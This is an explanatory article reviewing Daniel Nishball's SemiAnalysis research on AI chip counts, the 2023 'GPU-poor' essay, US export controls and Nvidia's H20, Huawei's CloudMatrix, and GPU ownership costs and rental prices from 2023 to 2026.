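# Daniel Nishball's SemiAnalysis reporting on AI datacenters, GPU costs and chip export controls

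## Nishball's role at SemiAnalysis and the 2023 essay on the "GPU-poor"

Daniel Nishball is Director of Research at SemiAnalysis, an independent firm that studies the semiconductor and AI industries. Since 2023 he has co-written reports, mostly with the firm's founder, Dylan Patel, on how many AI chips each company owns, what the chips cost, how much electricity they need and which of them China can buy. AI companies publish little of this information, so people who forecast AI progress or write AI policy often rely on outside estimates like these.

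Daniel Nishball's profile on the SemiAnalysis website, *Dan Nishball*, lists his research areas as networking and optics, AI systems, and the systems and economics of neoclouds, which are cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips. It doesn't mention his career before SemiAnalysis. His byline had appeared in the firm's newsletter by August 2023, on the essay that gave the industry the terms "GPU-rich" and "GPU-poor".

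### How the firm builds its estimates

In *The State of Silicon and the GPU Poors*, a Latent Space podcast interview from late 2023, Patel said he had consulted for the chip industry since 2017, started a blog in November 2021 and begun hiring the next year. He also explained how to estimate the number of chips a company has when it keeps that number secret. He said most people in Google's AI division, for example, do not know how many of the company's own AI chips are on the way. An outsider can still look at what Google has ordered, which contractor assembles the boxes, who helps with testing and who licenses parts of the design, then estimate the number of chips from those companies' business.

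SemiAnalysis now sells a model that tracks AI chip shipments this way, working from manufacturing equipment, silicon wafers and packaging orders up to shipments for more than 60 customers. Every finished chip needs a wafer and a package, so upstream orders put a fairly firm limit on output, but they are a much weaker guide to how buyers use the chips.

SemiAnalysis compiles its *Datacenter Industry Model*, which covers more than 6,000 facilities, from property records, permits, freedom-of-information requests and satellite images. The firm also relies on industry contacts. In a job advertisement, it asks analysts to build relationships with chip vendors and large cloud companies and to use those conversations in its research. These relationships are not always friendly. Patel told Brown, in *How Dylan Patel and SemiAnalysis Grabbed Sway in Silicon Valley*, that Nvidia, the dominant maker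 of AI chips, had once briefly barred him from its events.

The newsletter is the public part of a business that sells databases, data feeds and consulting to cloud companies, chip vendors and investors, some of whom are also subjects of the reports. Clients pay partly to hear things first. Patel, Xie, Nishball and nine others (2025) write in *TPUv7* that the firm told clients in early September 2025 that Anthropic would take at least a million of Google's chips. Anthropic and Google confirmed the deal in October, and newsletter readers got the full analysis in late November.

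All this makes the work hard to check. A SemiAnalysis report often puts its conclusion in the free part and the supporting tables behind the paywall. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* contrasts SemiAnalysis's datacenter model, which only customers can see, with that of the research group Epoch AI, which publishes its method. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes counting the cooling units and fans in a satellite image, then using a model of cooling to estimate the power of the computers inside.

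Shared bylines add a smaller problem, because they don't show who wrote which part. Myron Xie leads the chip-shipment model, according to SemiAnalysis' *Myron Xie*, and RAISE Summit's *Jeremie Eliahou Ontiveros* describes Eliahou Ontiveros as the head of datacenter and energy research. A count of chips or megawatts in a report with Nishball's name on it may therefore well come from a colleague's database.

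### The basic terms

A GPU (graphics processing unit) is a chip that does many calculations in parallel. The H100 was Nvidia's main AI GPU in 2023 and 2024, and the A100 came before it. The TPU (tensor processing unit) is Google's own AI chip. Training means adjusting a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until it fits the data. Pretraining is the first stage and uses a very large body of text. Inference is running the finished model for users.

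A FLOP is one arithmetic operation. Training takes roughly six FLOP per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word), and inference takes roughly two. Meta trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, an open model from 2023, on 2 trillion tokens, which took about 6 × 70 billion × 2 trillion, or 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP.

Chips don't do useful work at their advertised peak speed all the time, and model FLOPs utilization, or MFU, is the share of that peak that goes into the model's arithmetic. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, let customers request clusters of up to 1,000 GPUs. Latent Space estimated that a cluster of that size would need about 43 days to repeat the Llama 2 run. If the GPUs were H100s, each with a peak near 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, they could in theory do 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP in that time, so the estimate implies an MFU of about 23%. A firm with 20,000 of the same chips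 and the same MFU would finish in a little over two days.

Hyperscalers are the largest cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. They sometimes rent from neoclouds too. In *AI Neocloud Playbook and Anatomy*, Patel and Nishball (2024) put Microsoft's spending on neocloud GPUs at about $200 million a month. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a datacenter's total power divided by the power its computing equipment uses. At a PUE of 1.25, a site draws 125 megawatts to run 100 megawatts of computers.

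### What the essay argued

Patel and Nishball (2023), in *Google Gemini Eats The World*, write that firms cluster at two extremes in their access to computing power. A handful had more than 20,000 A100 or H100 GPUs. They list OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, X and Meta as having the most computing power per researcher, with one person able to use hundreds or thousands of GPUs on a side project. Researchers were choosing employers partly for their GPU access, and Meta was using its own to recruit.

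The GPU-poor were everyone else, and the essay makes two different complaints about them. The first is that open-source developers were wasting their skill by adapting models on GPUs with too little memory and chasing places on public leaderboards that rewarded style over accuracy. Patel and Nishball wanted them to work on cleaner training sets of more than 10 trillion tokens, and on "mixture of experts" models, which use only part of their parameters for each token. They also recommended speculative decoding, in which a method that needs little compute drafts several tokens ahead and the large model checks them together.

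The essay also called for better ways to serve many customized models from shared hardware, because memory bandwidth makes serving a few users at a time inefficient. An H100 can do about 1,000 trillion operations a second but can read only 3.35 trillion bytes from its memory, or around 300 operations per byte. A model that answers one user at a time needs about one operation per byte, since each two-byte parameter takes part in two operations, so nearly all of the chip's arithmetic capacity sits idle. Handling many requests in one batch lets them share each read, but a small company with few customers cannot fill a batch.

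The other complaint was commercial. Hugging Face, Databricks (which had bought the model-training company MosaicML for $1.3 billion) and Together, a cloud company for open models, all had excellent researchers and strong business interest. But they lacked enough chips to train a base model even one generation behind the best, and without one, the authors argued, customers would go to Nvidia's own cloud service or to OpenAI. The firms had to buy hardware before they had the revenue, because customers would not come until they had built. The authors called European startups and state-backed supercomputers "completely uncompetitive" for lack of investment. With more than 3.5 million H100s expected worldwide by the end of 2024, they considered whatever the GPU-poor could do commercially "mostly irrelevant". They made an exception for learning and experimenting, for which a gaming GPU is fine.

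Figures from the time at least support the claim of a gap. Latent Space counted 4,424 working H100s at Together, compared with 100,000 that Meta was bringing online.

The essay contrasted all of these with Google, "the most compute rich firm in the world". Its evidence was a chart of advanced chips added each quarter, based on assumptions unfavorable to that conclusion. The chart assumed that OpenAI's stock of GPUs would quadruple in two years, but for Google it counted only the new TPUv5, leaving out every older TPU, the cheaper TPUv5e and the GPUs Google used internally. The free portion of the essay ends there. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, joked on Twitter that Google had got SemiAnalysis to publish its internal recruiting chart.

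### Testing the predictions

According to the essay, Google was on pace to exceed the pretraining compute of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, fivefold by the end of 2023, and had a clear path to twentyfold by the end of 2024.

The second number differs between copies. Lifeboat Foundation's repost, *Google Gemini Eats The World*, has "100x" where the newsletter has "20x". A second copy at the firm's older web address, SemiAnalysis' *Google Gemini Eats The World*, also has "20x". SemiAnalysis published both copies with the lower figure, so it could have corrected the number later, but a single repost is weak evidence that it did. It is therefore fairer to attribute the twentyfold figure to the authors.

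Patel and Nishball's later work is evidence against the fivefold forecast. In their June 2024 report on 100,000-GPU clusters, they estimated that Gemini Ultra, the largest of the models Google announced in December 2023, used a similar magnitude of training compute to GPT-4 or somewhat more, which probably means less than five times as much. The twentyfold forecast is harder to check because Google has not published the training compute of its 2024 models.

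Plausibly, the chip count was about right but the inference from it was wrong. A company that buys many chips doesn't have to use them all in one training run. Patel and colleagues noted in 2025 that Google's main AI workload until 2023 was the recommendation models behind search and advertising, which compete for the same machines.

The essay's broader claim about who would matter has held up better. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts the computing power of a single Google site in Nebraska at the equivalent of 199,000 H100s, ten times the essay's threshold for being GPU-rich. Revenue has concentrated too. In *Anthropic Growth and Bedrock Mix Drive AWS Margins Higher While Peers Lag*, Eliahou Ontiveros, Brookhart and colleagues (2026) estimate that frontier models, the most capable ones, bring in the vast majority of revenue from selling access to AI models. They put the yearly revenue of Amazon,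 Microsoft and Google from this business above $10 billion, and the neoclouds' at practically nothing. These revenue estimates are SemiAnalysis's own, so they are not an independent test, but having one's own base model does seem to have been worth about as much as the essay suggested.

In December 2024, the Chinese lab DeepSeek released V3, an open-weight model (one that anybody can download and run) close to the best American models of the day. Its technical report describes a cluster of 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. That number is a tenth of the essay's threshold, though it understates what the lab needed because it covers one training run and leaves out the experiments before it. Even so, V3 is hard to reconcile with the idea that labs outside the top group would produce nothing of consequence. DeepSeek built V3 by following the essay's technical advice,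 making it a mixture-of-experts model and training it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The essay was wrong to describe the GPU-poor as ignoring good engineering, because some of them were about to get very good at it.

### Google and Amazon, from 2023 to 2026

The essay's enthusiasm for Google was part of a wider SemiAnalysis view of the cloud companies that began before Nishball contributed to it. In *Amazon's Cloud Crisis*, which he wrote alone and published in March, Patel (2023) argued that Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud business, was losing its lead in computing. In April, Patel, George Cozma and Gerald Wong argued in a companion piece on Google's infrastructure that Google's skill at joining chips into large systems made up for individual chips that lagged Nvidia's.

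Nishball shares the byline on the 2025 report that returned to this argument. By then Google had trained Gemini 3 entirely on TPUs and had begun supplying the chips to other AI companies. Patel and colleagues ranked Gemini 3 as one of the two best models in the world. They estimated that 400,000 of Anthropic's million TPUs would come as finished racks worth about $10 billion, and that Anthropic would rent the other 600,000 from Google's cloud for about $42 billion.

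Their case for the TPU rests on total cost of ownership, the hourly cost of buying, financing, housing and powering a chip. They put Anthropic's price at $1.60 per TPU-hour, about 41% below the hourly cost of Nvidia's GB300, and concluded that Anthropic would pay about 52% less for each unit of useful training work. The second figure is larger because they assume an MFU of 40% on the TPU against 30% on the GB300, which gives 1.33 times as much useful work from the same peak speed. This more than offsets the TPU's lower peak speed, which is roughly 0.9 times that of the GB200, a chip closely related to the GB300. If the GB300 costs 1 per hour, the TPU costs 0.59, and dividing 0.59 by 0.9 × 1.33 gives about 0.49, or 51% less per unit of work, close to their 52%.

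The saving depends heavily on the 40% figure and shrinks to about a third if both chips run at 30%. The authors assumed the higher figure because Anthropic employs former Google compiler engineers and because Nvidia advertises peak speeds that its chips cannot sustain. In tests designed to maximize throughput, Nvidia's previous generation reached about 80% of its advertised peak and the newer one reached between 70% and 80%. But 40% is what the authors believed Anthropic could achieve, and they offered no measurement of an Anthropic training run. The break-even point is stronger support for their argument, since the TPU would still match the GB300 on cost at an MFU of only 19%.

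SemiAnalysis changed its mind about Amazon over the same period. *Amazon's AI Resurgence* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and colleagues, 2025) defended the earlier "cloud crisis" call but forecast a recovery built on Anthropic's use of Amazon's Trainium chips. Nishball did not work on that report, but he co-wrote *AWS Trainium3 Deep Dive* (Patel, Nishball and Chu, 2025) that December, which describes Amazon as behind in AI "for quite some time" but quickly becoming competitive. By May 2026, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues regarded AWS as the only large cloud business with truly rising profit margins, and they claimed credit for spotting both the fall and the rise. They deserve some of that credit, since by their figures AI was still only 10% of AWS revenue in early 2026, against 27% at Microsoft's cloud and 36% at Google's. But the 2023 article was subtitled "How AWS Will Lose The Future Of Computing",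 so SemiAnalysis does not deserve full credit for later forecasting a recovery.

Google's reversal went in the opposite direction and was larger. Kan, Brookhart and colleagues (2026), in the August report *Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking*, which Nishball did not co-write, ranked Gemini eighth or ninth among model families, behind the leading Chinese open models. They put Google's odds of regaining the top at basically zero. Google had the chips but had chosen to sell them, and more than a fifth of all TPU shipments from mid-2026 to the end of 2027 were going directly to its rival Anthropic. The 2023 essay had assumed that the firm with the most computing power would use it for its own models.

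Kan and colleagues considered the case for a recovery. Google had just overhauled the leadership of its AI division, and a new team could start afresh, perhaps by hiring the staff of a young AI company. They dismissed the idea because they blamed a bureaucratic, slow and timid culture rather than the people who had left. Their example was a chatbot that the division had a year before ChatGPT but was not allowed to release, for fear of disrupting Google's main business. That example supports the complaint about timidity, but it doesn't justify putting the odds of a recovery at zero. They also set no date by which their forecast could be judged, and they made it before Google released its next main model, Gemini 4.

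## US export controls and the chips Nvidia made for China, from October 2023

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, began requiring a license to sell the most powerful AI chips to China. The rule covered a chip only if it was fast both at arithmetic and at exchanging data with other chips, so Nvidia slowed the data links on the A100 and H100 and sold the slower versions in China as the A800 and H800. BIS closed this loophole on October 17, 2023, and within a month Nishball had co-written two reports on the consequences.

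### What the rule measures

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the data-link test and defined two quantities. One is total processing performance (TPP), which equals 2 × MacTOPS × bit length. MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-and-add steps a chip can do per second. Each step counts as two operations, so in practice TPP is the advertised speed in trillions of operations per second times the number of bits in the numbers the chip multiplies. A chip reaches a TPP of 4,800 with 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, or 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers. If it handles several lengths, the highest result counts.

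Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. Without it, as Patel, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Wafer Wars*, explain, a company could link many small chips, each under the TPP limit, into a supercomputer well above it. For chips that companies design or market for datacenters, the two measures combine like this:

| TPP | Performance density at which a sale needs a license |
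|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any |
| 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 or more |
| 1,600 to just under 2,400 | 3.2 or more |
| Under 1,600 | None |

Other chips, such as gaming GPUs, need a license only at a TPP of 4,800 or more. BIS would deny licenses for China by default, but it created an exception for datacenter chips below both 4,800 TPP and a density of 5.92 if the exporter gave the government advance notice.

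### How the H20 stayed under the limits

*Wafer Wars*, which Nishball wrote with Patel, Myron Xie and Wega Chu, came out a week after the rule and concluded that Nvidia could not design yet another chip for China. Nishball and his co-authors expected the density limit to push Nvidia back to the level of the V100, its 2017 chip, and thought large language models could not run efficiently on anything the rule allowed.

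They reversed this sixteen days later. In *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions*, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023) said they were surprised that Nvidia already had samples of three new chips, the H20, L20 and L2, and would start mass production within a month. The H20 was the largest, and the only one that needed CoWoS, an advanced packaging process then in short supply.

A Tom's Hardware forum thread, *Nvidia's defeatured H20 GPUs in China sell surprisingly well*, gives the H20's speed as 148 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Its TPP is therefore 148 × 16 = 2,368, about 1% below 2,400. At that TPP the density must stay under 3.2, so the chip needs more than 2,368 / 3.2 = 740 square millimeters. Nvidia made the H20 from the H100's 814-square-millimeter die with much of its capacity disabled, which gives a density of about 2.9. Nvidia could not have made the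 chip slightly faster with that die, because at a TPP of 2,400 the density limit drops to 1.6 and the chip would have needed 1,500 square millimeters.

The October report had ruled out this kind of design on the grounds that the regulation accounted for blank silicon, which is only partly true. The definition of area excludes dies with older, planar transistors, so a manufacturer can't lower the density by adding cheap silicon. But it includes the whole area of an advanced die, even circuits that the manufacturer has switched off.

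The October forecast was close on arithmetic speed, since the V100 peaks at 125 trillion operations per second and the H20 at 148 trillion. The mistake was assuming that arithmetic speed determines how useful a chip is. The H20's memory is more than four times as fast as the V100's, and the rule set no limit on memory speed. Because BIS had dropped the data-link test, Nvidia could also give the H20 the H100's full-speed links, which the H800 had lacked.

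### Why a slower chip can generate text faster

According to the November report, one of the new chips, the H20, was over 20% faster than the H100 at language-model inference. Memory bandwidth limits a chip's speed when it serves few users at a time, and the H20 reads 4.0 trillion bytes per second, about 19% more than the H100's 3.35 trillion. That accounts for nearly all of the claimed advantage, and the H20's larger memory (96 gigabytes against 80) may account for the rest.

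In training, by contrast, the chip processes many tokens each time it reads the model's parameters, so arithmetic becomes the limit. Ann Cao of the *South China Morning Post* reports a TPP of 15,832 for the H200, a later Nvidia chip with the same processor die as the H100 and better memory. The H20's TPP is 2,368, which makes it about 6.7 times slower at arithmetic. Repeating the Llama 2 run would take 43 days on 1,000 H100s and more than nine months on 1,000 H20s at the same MFU.

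Whether the H20 is faster than the H100 at inference depends on how many requests the chip processes at once. If each request in a batch needs one operation per byte, the H20 reaches its arithmetic limit at 148 / 4.0 = 37 requests, and the H100 at about 295. The H20 is faster up to about 44 requests, and beyond that the H100's lead grows until it is 6.7 times faster. The crossover shifts in real workloads. Long conversations favor the H20 because they need extra memory reads that users can't share, while processing a long prompt favors the H100 because it is mostly arithmetic. The 20% figure is plausible for lightly loaded chips, but it doesn't apply to all workloads.

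### Chinese demand and Huawei's alternative

Nvidia's compliant chips fell well short of what Chinese companies wanted. In *AI Datacenter Energy Dilemma*, a March 2024 report mainly about electricity, Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros expected H20 shipments to grow quickly from the second quarter. They added that these shipments would be nowhere near the 35% to 40% of world AI chip demand that Chinese imports would make up if the US allowed them. The free half of the report doesn't derive the range, and nobody can test it while the controls last. Most of the lost imports would have been Nvidia's, since Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* gives Nvidia 90% of China's AI computing before the controls.

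Chinese buyers could also turn to Huawei, whose Ascend chips are slower than Nvidia's. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, by Patel, Nishball, Xie and five others, described in April 2025 how Huawei compensates by connecting more chips. Its CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascend 910C chips, each able to communicate with every other, while Nvidia's competing GB200 NVL72 has 72 chips. Each Ascend is about a third as fast as one of Nvidia's chips, but Huawei's system as a whole reaches 300 quadrillion operations per second, almost twice the total for Nvidia's, and has 3.6 times the memory capacity.

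Nvidia keeps its 72 chips close enough together to connect them with copper. Huawei's system fills 16 racks, so it needs optical links and 6,912 devices to convert between electrical and optical signals. Nvidia announced a similar optical system for 256 H100s in 2022 but never put it into production because of its cost, power use and unreliability.

Huawei's system uses 4.1 times as much power as Nvidia's. Nvidia's does 2.6 times as much computing per watt according to the report's subtitle, 2.5 times according to its text, and 2.3 times according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*. Rounding could explain the differences. If each Ascend does exactly a third of the work of an Nvidia chip, Huawei's whole system is 1.78 times as fast as Nvidia's, and 4.1 / 1.78 is 2.3. The report treats the waste as tolerable in China, which has added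 as much generating capacity since 2011 as the entire US grid has.

In November 2023, SemiAnalysis described Huawei's Ascend 910B as a product of SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer. According to the 2025 report, however, Taiwan's TSMC made the vast majority of 910B and 910C chips. Huawei obtained about $500 million of TSMC wafers through another company, Sophgo, despite sanctions, and TSMC supplied 2.9 million dies in total. Samsung supplied 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs. The correction changes the policy lesson, because better enforcement could still restrict a chip that depends on foreign wafers and memory.

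### The dispute over selling to China

The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues for keeping the controls because Huawei cannot catch up with Nvidia. It cites DeepSeek researchers who found that the Ascend 910C performs about 60% as well as an H100. On this view, every good Nvidia chip sold to China adds computing power that Chinese labs could not get at home.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has argued the opposite. In May 2025 he called the controls a failure, said they had spurred Chinese competitors, and said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen to 50% from almost 95% four years earlier. Before BIS wrote the 2023 rule, a member of Congress passed on a constituent's similar warning that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would fill the gap. BIS replied that it shared the concern about putting US companies at a disadvantage.

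The SemiAnalysis findings support arguments both for and against export controls. The H20's inference speed supports tighter rules, because it showed that the 2023 rule left something valuable uncontrolled. Both sides can cite the 35% to 40% estimate, as a measure of either lost sales or computing power denied to China. Huang's side can cite the CloudMatrix as a competitive substitute, but its foreign parts support the case for enforcement.

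The CloudMatrix report urges the US government to act on the remaining gaps, and *Wafer Wars* calls the accompanying limits on chipmaking equipment much too lenient. They have eight and four authors respectively, so neither position can be attributed to Nishball alone. He did not co-write SemiAnalysis's September 2023 article declaring that US sanctions had failed.

The Trump administration halted H20 exports in April 2025 and reversed the decision three months later, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. Chinese regulators then banned purchases of the H20. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, notes that the Chinese ban was ostensibly meant to promote Chinese chips but may have been a way to bargain for better American ones.

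In January 2026 BIS went much further and agreed to consider sales of the H200 and similar chips case by case. *BIS Paves the Way for Chip Exports to China* (Willkie Farr & Gallagher, 2026) gives the new limits as a TPP under 21,000, more than four times the old limit of 4,800, and a memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes per second. In March the Institute for Progress estimated that the rule could allow sales of up to a million chips, with about four times as much computing power as China could manufacture that year.

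BIS approved the sale of more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). The licensing records label these entries "Approved, not shipped", so the figure doesn't count deliveries.

Early evidence goes against the hope that sales would slow China's own chipmakers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) found no sign that the new policy was changing China's push for domestic chips. The analysts Cao interviewed expected the H200 to add to China's computing power without directly threatening local suppliers. Huang could still be right that the controls started that push, and lifting them may have come too late to stop it.

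There is little evidence that SemiAnalysis prompted the memory-bandwidth limit, although its November 2023 report had raised the issue that the limit covers. Chip engineers already knew that bandwidth matters for inference, and the H20 remained legal for 17 months after the report. The clearest uptake was in the trade press, where Fierce Electronics repeated the 20% claim and Tom's Hardware covered the CloudMatrix analysis. Policy researchers did influence the SemiAnalysis reports, since *Wafer Wars* credits graphics to Lennart Heim, who studies AI and computing policy, and to the Center for Strategic and International Studies.

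### Smuggling and remote access

Companies can also get around export limits by buying chips elsewhere or renting them abroad. In May 2026 BIS issued guidance saying that the license requirement also covers overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies, and had done so since 2023. Quartz reports that the question was whether such subsidiaries, in countries like Malaysia, had been able to buy Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips without licenses.

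A further rule took effect on November 19, 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), datacenters need a license to use controlled chips if they provide significant computing power to Chinese-headquartered companies. The rule also requires licenses for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except those to qualifying US-headquartered buyers.

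Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3 that he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China, as Mollman (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, but maintained that Nvidia had complied with the controls. When senators asked about Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer, he said Nvidia had found no proof that it smuggled chips, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026), and the Justice Department is also investigating.

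The hearing transcript published by Hendrix (2026) shows unusual agreement between the parties. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman, wanted the door to China "slammed shut", and Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat, accused Huang of raising profits at the expense of national security. Mollman and Feldman (2026) report in *Jensen Huang hearing* that the committee also authorized a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick if he does not appear on December 17.

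*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel, Sherman and five others, 2026), which SemiAnalysis published the next day, estimates that restricted Nvidia chips with a combined power of more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. That would be roughly a million H100s, at about 1.4 kilowatts for each chip and its share of the server and network, which is more than the number of chips BIS had approved for legal sale by May. Each newer chip draws more power, so the actual count is probably lower. Huang's testimony supports the claim that smuggling happens, but not an estimate of its size.

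## What a GPU costs to own and rent, from December 2023 to 2026

In late 2023, SemiAnalysis kept receiving proposals from more than a dozen companies trying to raise money to build GPU clouds. In *GPU Cloud Economics Explained*, Patel and Nishball (2023) explain why so many newcomers thought they could compete with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. They divide a server's total cost of ownership into the capital cost of buying and financing it and the cost of hosting it in a colocation facility, a datacenter that rents out space, power and cooling.

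| Monthly cost | CPU server | Eight-GPU H100 server |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | $301 | $7,025 |
| Hosting | $220 | $1,871 |
| Total | $521 | $8,896 |
| Hosting as a share of the total | 42% | 21% |

Dividing $8,896 by eight GPUs and the 730 hours in a month gives $1.52 per GPU-hour. Patel and Nishball put the cost at $1.525 for a fairly poor operator that borrows at 13% interest. At the time, customers with the best deals paid around $2 an hour, and desperate customers paid more than $3.

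The large clouds run very efficient datacenters, with a PUE close to 1, while most colocation sites are at 1.4 or worse. If hosting costs fall in proportion to total power use, an assumption that favors the large clouds, going from a PUE of 1.4 to 1.1 cuts them by 21%. That takes 9% off the cost of a CPU server but only 4.5% off the cost of a GPU server, because most of a GPU server's cost is hardware, and the hardware price includes Nvidia's very high profit margin. The large clouds' software also matters less, since AI customers tend to rent whole servers for long periods and need few extra services. Amazon trained its own Titan model with Nvidia's software, not SageMaker, the platform it sells to customers.

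Patel and Nishball warned that many assumptions in this simple model were unrealistic, and put a more realistic version behind the paywall. The calculations below use their published figures but are not theirs. If a GPU sits idle 20% of the time and its costs stay the same, each rented hour costs the owner $1.90. At 40% idle, it costs $2.54. A cloud that charges $2 an hour breaks even when its GPUs are rented 76% of the time.

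The useful life of the chip matters as much. The free part of the article gives no repayment period, but if the $7,025 is the monthly payment on a five-year loan, the operator borrowed about $309,000 per server. Repaying that over three years would raise the cost to $2.10 an hour, and repaying it over eight would lower the cost to $1.21. CoreWeave, the largest neocloud, had pitched eight-year lifetimes, which the authors called "utter nonsense". On the same five-year loan, cutting the interest rate from 13% to 6% saves 18 cents an hour, more than twice the saving from the better PUE. The large clouds therefore keep an advantage in GPUs, but it comes more from cheap borrowing than from good engineering.

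### The neocloud playbook

In their October 2024 playbook, Patel and Nishball divided the market into four types of provider. Hyperscalers have the lowest cost of capital but charge the most. The largest of the "neocloud giants" (CoreWeave, Crusoe, Lambda Labs and Nebius) had or planned well over 100,000 H100s' worth of GPUs. A few dozen "emerging neoclouds", most with fewer than 10,000 GPUs, pay more to borrow. Brokers and marketplaces match owners with renters and own no GPUs. Patel and Nishball expected neoclouds to grow to more than a third of all GPU demand.

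Hardware makes up most of the cost, so the free half of the playbook is largely about how to order less of it. Its example is a cluster of 1,024 H100s in 128 servers. Choosing a cheaper Intel processor, halving its usual memory, and leaving out Nvidia's network co-processors cuts the cost of each server from $270,000 to $256,400.

The network offers larger savings in percentage terms. Nvidia's standard design keeps its two layers of switches in separate racks, too far apart for copper, so every link must be optical. Putting the racks side by side lets copper cables join the two layers, which cuts the cost of the network between GPUs by 24.9% at the same performance. Using eight top-layer switches instead of 16 raises the saving to 31.6%, but halves the capacity between groups of 256 GPUs. The authors reason that no single copy of a model on such a cluster would span more than 256 GPUs, so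 the heaviest traffic would stay inside a group. They advise against a layout that would save 34.8%, because it performed badly in their simulation when many GPUs sent data at once.

Together, the changes reduce the cost per server from about $318,000 to $283,000, excluding storage. That 11% cut in capital cost would save about 13 cents per GPU-hour under the 2023 model. The half of the playbook that covers rents and returns is behind the paywall.

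### The fall and rise of H100 rents

If money is the only real barrier to entry, rents should fall as more companies enter. Patel, Chen and Nishball (2025) reported in *The GPU Cloud ClusterMAX™ Rating System* in March 2025 that rents had fallen in this way. They counted more than 100 providers, called it a buyers' market and expected prices to keep falling as Nvidia shipped Blackwell, the generation after the H100's Hopper. Jensen Huang had said the week before that once Blackwell shipped in volume, "you couldn't even give Hoppers away".

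Their forecasting model starts from the number of each type of chip in use, what each costs to own and how much work it does per hour. It uses these to calculate an average cost per unit of work, giving more weight to the more common chips. Multiplying that average by the work an H100 does per hour gives what an H100 should rent for. In their example, if Nvidia's GB200 sets the market price and rents for $2.20, an H100 has to rent for $0.98 to compete. (They describe this as 65% lower, but it is 55% lower.) They reported that their April 2024 forecasts for H100s had been accurate to within 2% or 3% a year later.

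With its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, SemiAnalysis published a history of rents for one-year contracts. Each range covers the middle half of the prices in the firm's data.

| Period | One-year H100 contract, per GPU-hour |
|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | $2.70–3.40 |
| Second quarter of 2024 | $2.20–2.50 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | $1.90–2.10 |
| October 2025 | $1.45–1.95 |
| January 2026 | $1.50–2.05 |
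| March 2026 | $2.00–2.70 |
| April 2026 | $2.10–2.70 |

The midpoint fell 44% between early 2023 and October 2025, to $1.70. At that rent, an operator with the costs in the 2023 model would have had to rent out its GPUs 90% of the time to break even. The midpoint then rose to $2.35 by March 2026, the same as two years earlier, and to $2.40 in April, the latest dated figure. The same page also gives an undated figure of $2.82, from an index that mixes contracts with short-term rentals. In July, *Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity* (Nishball, Cheang and Fong, 2026) still described a seller's market for short rentals, in which some neoclouds demanded payment for the whole contract in advance.

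SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) attributes the reversal to demand and supply. Open-weight models had kept H100s busy in late 2025, and then AI coding agents and image and video generators began using far more computing power. Memory prices also jumped. Server makers raised their prices by more than the extra cost of the memory, and some operators delayed or abandoned new clusters. AI labs renewed their leases on old H100s, so those chips never came back on the market.

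That account is plausible, and it shows a weakness in the forecasting model. Deriving rent from the average cost of computing makes sense when buyers can choose between chips, but when everything is sold out, rent depends on what the most eager customers will pay. SemiAnalysis recalled in 2026 that "most market observers" had expected rents to fall steeply. It had expected the same, and in March 2025 its analysts urged clouds to sign long contracts as protection against falling prices. A year later the firm listed clouds with short contracts among the main winners, because they could raise their prices sooner.

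It also predicted further increases, on the grounds that AI tools return five to ten times what they cost. Its main evidence for that return was its own staff's experience, which is weak support for a claim about the whole market.

### Whether newer chips were cheaper to use

The $0.98 example depended on the GB200 doing training work for 56% less than the H100. Five months later, Patel and Nishball (2025) tested that comparison in *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks*. A rack of 72 GB200s cost a typical hyperscaler about $3.9 million with networking and storage, or $54,000 per GPU, compared with $31,000 for an H100. Including running costs, the GB200 was about 1.6 times as expensive, so it had to be at least 1.6 times as fast to be worth buying.

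Nobody had yet completed a very large training run on the GB200, because its software was immature and the copper links inside the rack kept failing. The detailed results are behind the paywall, but *AI compute* (2025), from the investor newsletter UncoverAlpha, reports that the GB200 still hadn't beaten the H100 on performance per dollar in May 2025, about three months after the first shipments. It suggests that this had changed by July.

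Better Nvidia software also improved the H100's performance during 2024. In a test that trained a GPT-3-sized model on 128 H100s, MFU rose from 34% to 54%. With 8-bit numbers, the cost of training on the same hardware fell from 72 cents to 54 cents per million tokens. These improvements and the delay of the H100's successor probably helped H100 rents hold up.

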